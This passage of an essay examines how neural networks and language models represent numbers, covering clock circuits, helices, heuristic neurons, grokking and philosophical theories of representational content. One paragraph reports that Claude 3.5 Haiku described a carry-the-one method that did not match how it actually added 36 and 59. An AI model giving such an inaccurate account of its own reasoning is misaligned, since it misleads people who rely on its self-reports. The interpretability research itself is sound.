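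The likeliest continuation of a text is wrong less often for sums than for capitals, because the answer to a sum doesn't change and most sums in print are correct. "Two plus two equals" may well continue with "five" in an essay on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but the likeliest continuation of an ordinary sum is the right answer. GPT-J had only pre-training, so on Williams's account its task is to predict text, and adding correctly is a very good way to predict the text of a sum.

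### Peaks without remainders

Several of the researchers who found waves in GPT-2-XL later asked where they come from. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues report peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, other designs such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed list of decimals. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. A table of counts does no arithmetic, so the peaks alone are weak evidence that a model has learned arithmetic.

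Fu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which was whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained three networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with a single token for each number from 0 to 999. One was a transformer, one was a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) and one was an LSTM (a recurrent design from 1997). On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

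| System | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Remainder modulo 2 | Remainder modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Counts of each number | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A score of 85 for predicting numbers modulo 10 means the probe was right about 87% of the time. The LSTM failed even though its period-10 waves were stronger than the transformer's.

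Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. A peak means that numbers with different remainders have different *average* states. Without one, the averages coincide and the probe has nothing to work with. But the averages can differ while the individual states are hopelessly mixed. Suppose we place each number on a line by taking its last digit and adding some multiple of the number of whole tens it contains:

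| Number | Last digit + 0.01 × tens | Last digit + 20 × tens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 13 | 3.01 | 23 |
| 993 | 3.99 | 1,983 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 14 | 4.01 | 24 |
| 994 | 4.99 | 1,984 |

In both codes, numbers ending in 4 are on average one unit further along the line than numbers ending in 3, so the peak at period 10 is equally high. In the first code, nine cuts divide the line into ten stretches, one for each last digit. In the second, the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear probe can still make only nine cuts, so it can classify at most 10.9% of the thousand numbers correctly.

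The LSTM's embeddings have a similar problem to the second code, because differences among numbers with the same remainder obscure the periodic pattern. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a running total like a transformer's residual stream, raised its scores to 85 for modulo 2 and 39 for modulo 10.

Fu and colleagues warn that in earlier studies researchers, including themselves, inferred too much from peaks. The warning applies less strongly where researchers also intervened on the waves, as they did with the network that adds modulo 113 and with GPT-J's helix.

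### Which parts of the text matter?

To find out what the transformer's remainders depend on, Fu and colleagues retrained it on altered versions of the same text:

| Change to the training | Score modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
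| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies kept | Chance |

The peaks survived every change, including the last, which preserves nothing about the numbers except how common they are.

The most telling result comes from the model with only one number visible at a time. It never had access to a whole sum, yet a probe could read remainders modulo 10 from its embeddings far better than chance and scored 85.9 at telling odd from even. Much of the structure must therefore come from the words around individual numbers. For example, people write "about 30" more often than "about 31". The rest depends on numbers appearing together, as they do in sums but also in dates, lists and prices.

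This structure may still help with arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues gave two of the models extra training on long sums, the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But replacing the numbers also removed everything else the second model could have learned about them from the text, so we can't attribute the difference to the remainders alone.

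Larger models have some structure that is harder to trace to decimal notation. A number's last digit doesn't help predict its remainder modulo 7, and most of the models that Fu and colleagues probed scored at or near chance for that modulus, but DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 84.4. It could have learned this from multiplication tables and other text about divisibility, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

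### Learning from sums alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition. For numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each one into three-digit chunks. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the model has to add 456 and 800, write 256 and carry 1. Each chunk of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

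When every number and answer was a single token below 1,000, no sum wrapped around, and the probes for remainders stayed near chance. Yet one of these runs began to answer unseen sums correctly. So a network can learn to add without having readable remainders in its embeddings, and whether it has them depends partly on how the tokenizer splits numerals.

The base matters too. With six-digit sums, only the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 were readable in base 15, and none were readable in base 16. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network can divide the problem into smaller independent ones when the base is a product of smaller numbers that share no prime factor, as 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5) are and 16 is not. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks that add modulo 113 still learn circles, even though 113 is prime and doesn't split either.

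### Circles from word co-occurrence

A circle can arise without any arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that how often two months appear near each other in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. April and June, for example, appear together about as often as July and September. They call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes how often they appear together.

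Simple word embeddings place words so that the dot product of two positions reflects how much more often than chance the words occur together. Suppose that for months i and j this excess is cos(w(i − j)), where w is 30°, a twelfth of a turn. By the identity behind the clock circuit's final scores,

cos(w(i − j)) = cos(wi)cos(wj) + sin(wi)sin(wj)

The right-hand side is the dot product of two points on a circle, so placing the months evenly around a circle reproduces the pattern exactly. Real co-occurrence is more complicated, but any pattern that depends only on the gap between months is a sum of such waves, and each wave gives its own circle. The slowest wave is the strongest for months, so the most prominent circle goes round once a year.

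The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed the information about which months occur together, because other words also occur more with some months than with others. "Ski" goes with December, for example, and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. In this case the text statistics reflect the real seasons, but the embedding method has access only to the words.

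Embeddings of years lie along a smooth curve, except for kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. Calendar arithmetic doesn't distinguish 1943 from any other year, so the kinks reflect the text rather than the arithmetic. Tokenization also affects the structure. Gemma 2 2B processes years digit by digit, and its states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar.

The symmetry doesn't by itself explain the peaks at 2, 5 and 10. If co-occurrence simply fades as the gap between numbers grows, faster waves are steadily weaker and no period stands out. The peaks seem to need another cause, such as a preference for round numbers. How often numbers appear in text is also Cacioli's explanation for the logarithmic spacing of number states. In a count of six million whole numbers in web pages, a number's frequency fell roughly as a power of its size, which makes numbers near 10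 about six times as common as numbers near 100.

Llama's circle of months probably comes from text too, since the model doesn't use it to add. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama can't reliably do even explicit arithmetic modulo 12.

### Numbers as strings

Text also presents numbers as strings of characters, and 911 may be a quantity or a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with distance on a roughly logarithmic scale and with *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. By edit distance, 100 is as close to 200 as it is to 101.

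On average, numerical distance explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance 21%, and the two together 73%. Labelling the inputs as strings raised edit distance's share to 31%, and labelling them as integers lowered it to 16%. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 4, edit distance became the better predictor for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that the models rely more on the characters when the notation is unfamiliar.

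The mixture can cause mistakes. In one test, a model has to choose whether 685 or 791 parts per million is closer to a target concentration of 785. In problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose the number with similar digits, here 685, 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did. Levy and Geva saw a related pattern when Llama 3 8B added several numbers. About 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which often wasn't the last. If the correct total was 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834.

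### Notation or number?

The waves reflect facts about numbers as well as decimal notation. The choice of ten comes from notation, since a society that counted in fifteens would presumably have produced models with other periods. But the last digit of a decimal numeral is the number's remainder after division by 10, so a state that tracks the digit also tracks the remainder. The rule for adding last digits is a fact of arithmetic.

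Some evidence suggests that the states represent the remainder rather than the character. Levy and Geva trained their digit probes only on numerals, but report that the probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes wave-like codes in six models from three families, based on numbers in ordinary sentences rather than in sums.

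The strongest evidence comes from Feucht and colleagues, who fitted probes for the decimal waves on ordinary sums and then used them to alter Llama's states during questions about months. For "four months after March", turning the waves from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Changes of this kind generally worked, though the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal. The question contains no numerals, so the waves can't simply be copies of digits from the text. They seem to be part of a general method of adding that works in tens because people write numbers that way.

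A textual origin also doesn't settle what the states represent. On Williams's approach, training history helps to determine the task, but what the states represent depends on the correspondence that explains the model's success at that task. A model could learn an arrangement of numbers from words such as "about" and "ski" and later use it to add. When the text contains sums, explaining the text also involves arithmetic, because people who write "37 + 38 = 75" have usually worked it out.

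### Experiments that could separate them

Researchers could train a model on text with every number rewritten in base 15, so that 50 becomes "35" and 100 becomes "6A". The text would still mention multiples of ten unusually often, so the number frequencies should still show a peak at period 10. If the remainders readable from the model's states changed from those for division by 2, 5 and 10 to those for division by 3, 5 and 15, they would depend on the digits the model reads. If they stayed the same, they would depend more on which quantities people choose to mention.

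A second experiment could make the text and the sums support different arrangements of the number tokens. Researchers would shuffle the names of the numbers in ordinary text, so that "50" always appears where "37" used to, but leave a large set of correct sums unchanged. They could then check which arrangement the embeddings follow, and whether later layers convert one into the other before adding. Fu and colleagues altered all the numbers in their corpus at once, so we can't answer these questions from their results.

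Williams's own proposal would work on existing models. The number 911 probably occurs near words that have little to do with 910 or 912, because it is used as a telephone number. One could move the model's state for 911 towards the point given by the helix formula or the point predicted by word co-occurrence, then test the model on both sums and ordinary sentences. If the first change helped only with sums and the second only with sentences, the state's match with arithmetic would explain the model's success on sums, and its match with text would explain its success on sentences. It would then be a mistake to look for a single content that the state has in every task.

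## What if a network does arithmetic with a patchwork of heuristics?

The clock circuit treats every sum in the same way, so a single mapping can match it with addition. A language model might instead rely on many small rules that each cover only some sums. Its match with arithmetic could then be incomplete, and a theory that derives content from the match would have to explain what the states represent in that case.

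### Rules in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found such rules in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. To see which components affected the answer, they replaced each component's activity on a problem such as 226 − 68 with its activity on an unrelated one, such as 21 + 17. As in GPT-J's addition, a few attention heads in Llama3-8B carry the inputs to the equals sign, where neurons from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. The components they identified preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's score on problems the model can solve. Testing neurons one at a time, they found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation.

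They then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two input numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal inputs. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same classification to the neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for addition whether the problem is written in symbols, code or words. On sums written in symbols, 808 neurons responded to the digits of the result, 596 to its remainder and 387 to its range, with some neurons in more than one group.

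A few such rules can together determine an answer. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 would favour 31 candidates. A rule for results that end in 8 would favour 158, 168 and 178 among these, and a rule for a tens digit of 5 would favour 158 over the other two. Each rule slightly raises the scores of its candidates, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic test to match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. Deleting all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually reduced accuracy less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

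They deny that there is one algorithm mainly because the rules are separate and unreliable. For example, a neuron for problems whose first number is even might be active for most of those numbers but not for 226. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable rule neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. They argue that a genuine algorithm would be more robust. They acknowledge that they chose the kinds of rule by looking for patterns people can recognise, which may not be how the model divides up the task.

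### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a stand-in for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They then followed the effects of one feature on another. Two paths run in parallel:

- On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
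- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate one for that pair of endings. This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 without changing the answer.

The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Without such features, a neuron that adds up its inputs can't detect sums of 5. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because these combine the same four contributions in different pairs.

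When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its account is therefore a poor guide to which structure it uses.

The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. The entry was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

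The citation doesn't mention 1959, so the 9 must come from what the model has learned about the journal. This is evidence that the entry isn't tied to the characters "6" and "9" in the text. But these are selected cases, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Rival accounts, or two descriptions of one mechanism?

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B supposedly add with a bag of heuristics, yet they are also two of the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. The two accounts are compatible if the rules come from the helix's waves. Let s be the sum, and suppose a neuron is active when

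cos(2π(s − 165)/100) > 0.58

This neuron is active for sums from 150 to 180, so it seems to implement a range rule. It is also active for sums from 50 to 80, but the straight-line component could exclude those. A similar threshold on a wave of period 5 gives a rule about remainders after division by 5.

Two studies provide direct evidence for this connection. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of straight lines and the helix's waves. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about 75% of the performance. Feucht and colleagues found that each of Llama's 28 addition neurons follows a wave and writes its output to the circle with the same period.

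The deletion experiments don't favour heuristics over a clock. First-layer neurons in small clock networks are active only on approximate cosets, so a suitable version of the heuristics test would classify them as rules too, and deleting them would do the most damage to the sums on which they are active. The gaps in the rules are better evidence for a patchwork, although a noisy clock could also have gaps.

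Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the helix evidence doesn't establish a single algorithm either. For addition, the most plausible reading seems to be that many of the rules are the waves as they appear in individual neurons. This reading has less support for other operations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the helix performed worse than a plain statistical fit on multiplication and division.

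In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suggest that some of the rules are parts of circuits for particular digits. When they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 and replaced the activity of its units circuit with the activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer changed from 578 to 573. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. A neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. However, they inspected only a sample of neurons. About 60% of the neurons in each layer also belonged to one of the circuits, so the circuits are not small or isolated.

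Carrying seems to happen outside the units circuit. When this circuit received the activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the swap mainly favoured 572, not 582.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Llama's 28 neurons as a "truly general and reliable algorithm" and argues that such circuits support attributing understanding to a model. The neurons are general across subjects, but this doesn't establish that they would generalise to longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports a method that raised a probe's accuracy at reading the sum's last digit from 12.7% to 84.8% in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

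### Representation by degrees

In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins compares representation in a computer to mathematical modelling. An equation can fit data more or less closely, and it may fit one system better than another. Asking which system it really represents would be a misunderstanding. Cummins holds that the same is true of a computational state. It represents something to a degree, relative to a *target*, which here means the function we are treating the system as simulating.

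Cummins's example of an imperfect match is Galileo's geometry, which couldn't capture the motion of bodies exactly. We say that it misrepresented motion rather than failed to represent it. It was much better than its competitors, and we can specify the conditions under which it works well. On this view, failure counts as misrepresentation when it "isn't too bad", especially if we can identify the errors and more or less correct or avoid them.

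A system that simulates addition imperfectly also perfectly simulates a stranger function, one that includes all the system's errors. One could object that the system therefore represents that function without error. Cummins replies that we can say this, but the system is still an imperfect simulation of addition too. Which answers count as mistakes depends on which function we choose as the target.

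### A patchwork for single digits

How close a match is depends on what we measure. Consider an invented device, Patchwork A, that adds two numbers from 0 to 9, so every sum is below 20. It has two rules:

1. Look up the last digit of the sum in a complete table.
2. Put a 1 in front if both numbers are at least 5.

The first rule never fails. The second gives the right result for 7 + 8 but misses carries such as 7 + 4, so Patchwork A answers 1 instead of 11. Patchwork A misses 20 carries in total, from ten pairs of numbers in both orders. Patchwork B has extra rules that catch these carries when the larger number comes first, so it answers 11 to 7 + 4 but still 1 to 4 + 7. For comparison, a third device always answers 7.

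| Device | Correct sums | a + b = b + a, for different numbers | a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork A | 80 of 100 | 45 of 45 | 78 of 90 |
| Patchwork B | 90 of 100 | 35 of 45 | 86 of 90 |
| Always 7 | 8 of 100 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 90 |

Patchwork B gets more sums right than Patchwork A, but it violates the law that the order of the numbers being added doesn't matter. The device that always answers 7 satisfies that law, even though it doesn't add.

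The measures agree only when the match is perfect. The law in the last column and a + 0 = a together define addition, so a device that satisfied both in every case would get every sum right. When the match is imperfect, "80% isomorphic to addition" has no clear meaning until we say which relations we are counting.

### What would the patchwork's states represent?

Content itself may come in degrees. In Patchwork A, sums that start with 5 are always right, but only six of the ten that start with 9 are. The state for 9 might then represent nine less fully than the state for 5 represents five. This seems odd, because the fault is in the rule for carries, not in the state for 9. Cummins could reply that the degree belongs to the whole simulation, not to individual states, since what a state represents depends on the processes that use it.

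But then the degree also varies with how we pose the problem. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the same 2,520 multiplications in three formats. It answered 75% correctly when they were written in symbols, 97% when they were written in Python code, and 65% when they were written as word problems. It would be strange if the model's states were more about numbers when the problem was written in Python.

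Alternatively, the states could have definite contents that the system often handles badly. The state for 9 means nine, and Patchwork A answers 1 to 9 + 2 because it misses a carry. This explains the error better than a low grade for the match would. Similarly, when Llama gave the wrong month, as for 20 months after October, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the right total, 30 in this example, in 63% of their transfers to ordinary sums. Llama made the mistake later, when it turned the total into a month.

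Naganna and colleagues corrected more than 97% of a model's mistakes in addition and subtraction by copying the activity of shared neurons from a format in which the model succeeded to one in which it failed. The copied activity may have brought the right answer with it, so this result doesn't show that the model represented the numbers correctly when it failed.

For the number states to have definite content, there must also be a reason to treat addition as the target. Closeness of match can't be that reason, because Patchwork A matches its own faulty function better than it matches addition. For a trained network, the natural candidate is the task the checker trained it on.

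On a more cautious view, states have content only where the structure is intact. Both patchworks get the last digit of all 100 sums right, so they match addition modulo 10 perfectly. Their states could therefore represent last digits, even if the patchworks match the full sums too poorly for the states to represent full numbers.

The danger is that we could always choose the part that works. If we counted only the 80 sums that Patchwork A gets right, it could never make a mistake, and the disjunction problem would return. We therefore need an independent reason to treat a part of the structure as a unit, and interventions can provide one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing one entry in the addition table changed only the last digit of the year, turning 1995 into 1998, which suggests that the last-digit path is a separate part of the mechanism.

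A drawback of this view is that neither path in Haiku represents 95 by itself, since "ends in 5" is also true of 5, 15 and 1995, and "near 92" is true of several numbers. If the model represents 95 before it combines the paths, only the two paths together represent it.

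## What does the jump from memorising to generalising show?

The patchworks in the last section gave wrong answers wherever their rules had gaps. A network can get every training sum right by storing each answer separately. If training continues, a clock may replace the stored answers. Because the network's answers to the training sums stay the same, this change is a good test of whether content depends on structure or on rewarded answers.

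### How researchers found it

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. In their most dramatic example, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of solving the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of it right.

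The team called this late jump *grokking*, after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein's word for very deep understanding. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, they discovered it because someone went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, because the network has to fill in the missing entries. The network failed on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised the entries it saw but did not generalise within the allotted training, even when trained on 95% of the table.

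### Measuring the hidden progress

The network that adds modulo 113 had about 3,830 training sums. Its accuracy on the remaining sums jumped only after about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training set. To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues devised two *progress measures*, based on the five frequencies that the finished clock uses:

- *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when researchers keep only the clock's waves in its scores. It is low if the clock can find the answers by itself.
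- *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training sums when researchers remove the five frequencies and keep everything else. It is low if the network can answer from memory.

These measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
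| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The clock forms during the long middle phase, when the ordinary loss curves are flat. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps only during cleanup, as the network loses its memorised answers.

A gradual change inside the network can produce a sudden jump in accuracy because the network picks whichever answer has the highest score. Suppose that, for an unseen sum, the clock gives the right answer a lead of 2, but leftovers from memorised sums add 5 to the score of a wrong one, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the clock's lead grows to 6 and the leftovers shrink to 3, the network gets it right. All the sums rely on the same clock, so many of them change from wrong to right at about the same time.

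### The same answers from a different structure

Suppose 3 + 5 is one of the training sums. At epoch 1,400 the network produces 8 from memory, and at epoch 14,000 it computes 8 with the clock. The checker accepts both answers. Does the network's state for 3 represent the same thing at both times?

At epoch 1,400, the state for 3 only has to differ from the other states enough for the network to produce the right stored answers. On a structural theory, it resembles one of Revere's lanterns and may represent nothing more than the token "3". By epoch 14,000, its position on the circles helps determine the answer to every sum that contains 3. On this theory, the state has therefore gained numerical content, or at least a much better claim to it.

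A theory that bases a state's meaning only on rewarded answers seems to imply that the meaning doesn't change when the network starts to generalise. The answer 8 is right if and only if the number added to 5 is 3, and this was as true at epoch 1,400 as at epoch 14,000. On this view, the state meant three as soon as the network had memorised its sums.

A child who has memorised "seven eights are fifty-six" is presumably thinking about seven, even without working anything out. But the child can also count to seven and recognise seven apples, whereas the network at epoch 1,400 has only about 34 stored answers for each number in each position.

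### Which successes should count?

A success theorist could also count answers to unseen sums. The early network gets most of those wrong, so its state for 3 doesn't reliably lead to success when the number is three. On this view, the state's content changes at the jump, which fits the common practice of testing understanding with new examples.

However, this puts the change rather late. Nanda and colleagues found that excluded loss on the training sums started to rise at about epoch 1,400. The clock was therefore already helping the network get those sums right while its accuracy on unseen sums was still low. On Shea's account, how a system succeeds matters as well as how often, so the clock's match with addition could become relevant thousands of epochs before the jump.

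Something must also determine which answers to the unseen sums are correct. The checker never examines these sums during training, so the researchers decide that addition gives the right answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw on Kripke's "quus" argument to claim that a test on new examples only lengthens a finite record that still fits many rules.

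The success theorist could therefore count every possible sum, which would leave no unseen cases because the clock is finite. But, as with the patchworks, the early network's other answers are mistakes only if there is already a reason to treat addition as the target.

A network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would also succeed every time. On this version of the theory, its states would have the same contents as the clock's. The success theorist might accept this and say that the two networks represent the same numbers but process them differently.

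The philosopher Martin Davies distinguished merely conforming to a rule from having *tacit knowledge* of it. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs fit it. It has tacit knowledge if the rule, though not written down anywhere inside the system, also describes an internal structure that causes those outputs. The complete table merely conforms to addition, while the clock is a good candidate for tacit knowledge. Davies denied that neural networks meet the conditions for tacit knowledge, but Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can.

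In another experiment, the checker's verdicts did not always match correct addition. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at the University of Maryland put random errors into a network's training answers. The network first memorised the errors along with the correct answers. After grokking, it gave correct answers even to the training problems with wrong entries. It is more natural to say that the network had begun to add than that it had got worse. If only rewarded answers counted, though, it would have got worse, because the checker now rejected its answers to those problems.

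### Why the clock wins

If a table of answers satisfies the checker, something else must favour the clock. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trace this to *weight decay*, a second penalty used in many training procedures. It grows with the size of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. It does not depend on whether the answers are right.

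Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its loss by giving the right answers higher scores. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more *efficient* if it gives the right answers higher scores with the same total weight. A table needs more weight for each extra sum it stores, while a clock can handle new sums without changing. With enough training data, the clock should therefore be more efficient.

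Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on enough sums to produce almost pure clocks. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed more weight to reach a given score, but the clock networks did not. The delay has a separate cause. The network learns the clock more slowly than the table, and the delay disappeared in a simplified simulation where it learned both at the same speed.

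The theory also predicts that a network should use a table rather than the clock when the training set is small enough. The researchers tested this by training a network on every sum and then continuing with only a small subset. The network already answered that subset correctly, so there were no mistakes to correct. Yet the network's accuracy on the omitted sums fell almost to zero, a reversal they call *ungrokking*. They also looked for networks in which the table and the clock were evenly matched. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen sums.

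A table, a clock or a mixture can produce the same accepted answers, so the checker alone doesn't determine which one the network learns. This complicates any theory that uses training history to explain what the states are for, because part of the selection had nothing to do with correctness. Correctness still matters, though, because weight decay on its own would shrink every weight towards zero. The clock survives because it gives the right answers with relatively small weights.

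Weight decay can't fully explain the jump, since the network that took nearly a million steps to learn division was trained without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the standard training method may itself favour efficient circuits. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

Researchers still disagree about the role of weight size. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the total size of a network's weights fixed during training. The network generalised at every size they tried, but the delay before it generalised grew exponentially with the size. Over the range tested, weight size changed the delay by a factor of about 19, compared with about 2 for the learning rate. This seems compatible with the efficiency account, because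 a clock would still use a fixed total weight size more efficiently.

### Is it understanding?

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat the modulo-113 network as a striking example of *principled understanding*, which a system has when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They argue that the clock meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding, because it unifies thousands of facts under one principle, relies on true trigonometric identities, and extends to new cases.

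They call this understanding "crystallized" because the circuit no longer changes once training ends. "Fluid" understanding would involve finding a new rule on the spot. They also warn that language models run such circuits alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of these produced it.

The jump to generalising is strong evidence that the network has found a general principle. It is weaker evidence that the principle is about numbers, because the relabelled readings of the clock unify just as many facts. To claim that the network understands modular addition, and not just a pattern in how certain symbols combine, we need an independent account of what its states represent.

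### Changing the design and the medium

Yildirim (2026) showed in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* that the long delay can be avoided. A network's state has both a direction and a length, and Yildirim forced all the states to have the same length, so that only their directions could carry information. The design also limited the size of the final scores. On addition modulo 113, standard networks took an average of 54,160 epochs to generalise, while the altered ones took 2,400, or 2,480 without weight decay. Accuracy on training and unseen sums rose together, with no separate period of memorisation.

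The altered networks still used a clock-like code, since their accuracy stayed above 99% with only their five strongest frequencies. In these networks, numerical content would begin at roughly the same time under a structural theory as under a theory based on unseen sums. The long gap between those two starting points in the original network results partly from its design.

The same restriction prevented networks from learning to combine two reorderings of five items, a task in which the order of the reorderings matters. All ten altered networks memorised their training examples, but none generalised within 100,000 epochs, whereas eight of ten standard networks did. Yildirim concludes that the restriction helps only when it suits the structure of the task.

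Grokking also occurs in networks that produce pictures. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues used handwritten letters from A to W for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of D and F, for 3 and 5, the model had to draw an I, for 8. It drew by *diffusion*, starting from random noise and gradually turning it into a picture. When each letter had one fixed picture, the model memorised its training pairs first and drew the right letters for unseen pairs much later. Its activations contained waves at four main frequencies, which it multiplied together as the clock's identities require.

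With 256 different pictures of each letter, the model did the arithmetic early in the drawing process and improved the picture in the later steps. Kim and colleagues showed this by inserting a noisy picture of a wrong letter at different stages. The model could still turn it into the right letter if they inserted it early, but not after a certain point.

The training signal in these experiments compared pictures, and no numeral appeared anywhere. The model still learned circles, because the letters combined like residues. A success theorist could say that its states represent numbers, because the right letter depends on a sum, or only letters, because the model only has to draw a letter.

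## What should a theory say when structure and success disagree?

The model that drew letters would have received the same training signal whether its states represented numbers or letters. Every checker has this limit, because the reward is the same for any two contents that lead to the same output in every checked case.

### What a checker can settle

Automatic checkers are now a standard part of training language models to do mathematics. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, the model had to give its final answer to each mathematics problem in a fixed format, and a program compared that answer with the known one. The program did not grade the steps, so a model that remembered the answer would have received the same reward as one that worked it out.

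A checker can still rule out a lot. If it covers 15 of the 49 sums modulo 7, each of the other 34 could have any of seven answers, so about 5 × 10²⁸ tables agree with it. Once it covers all 49 sums, only one table is left, and a network that subtracts will fail. But many mechanisms could produce that table, and the tokens in it could stand for different things. A stricter checker might also examine a model's written working, but it would still be comparing symbols.

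### Three more ways to combine structure and function

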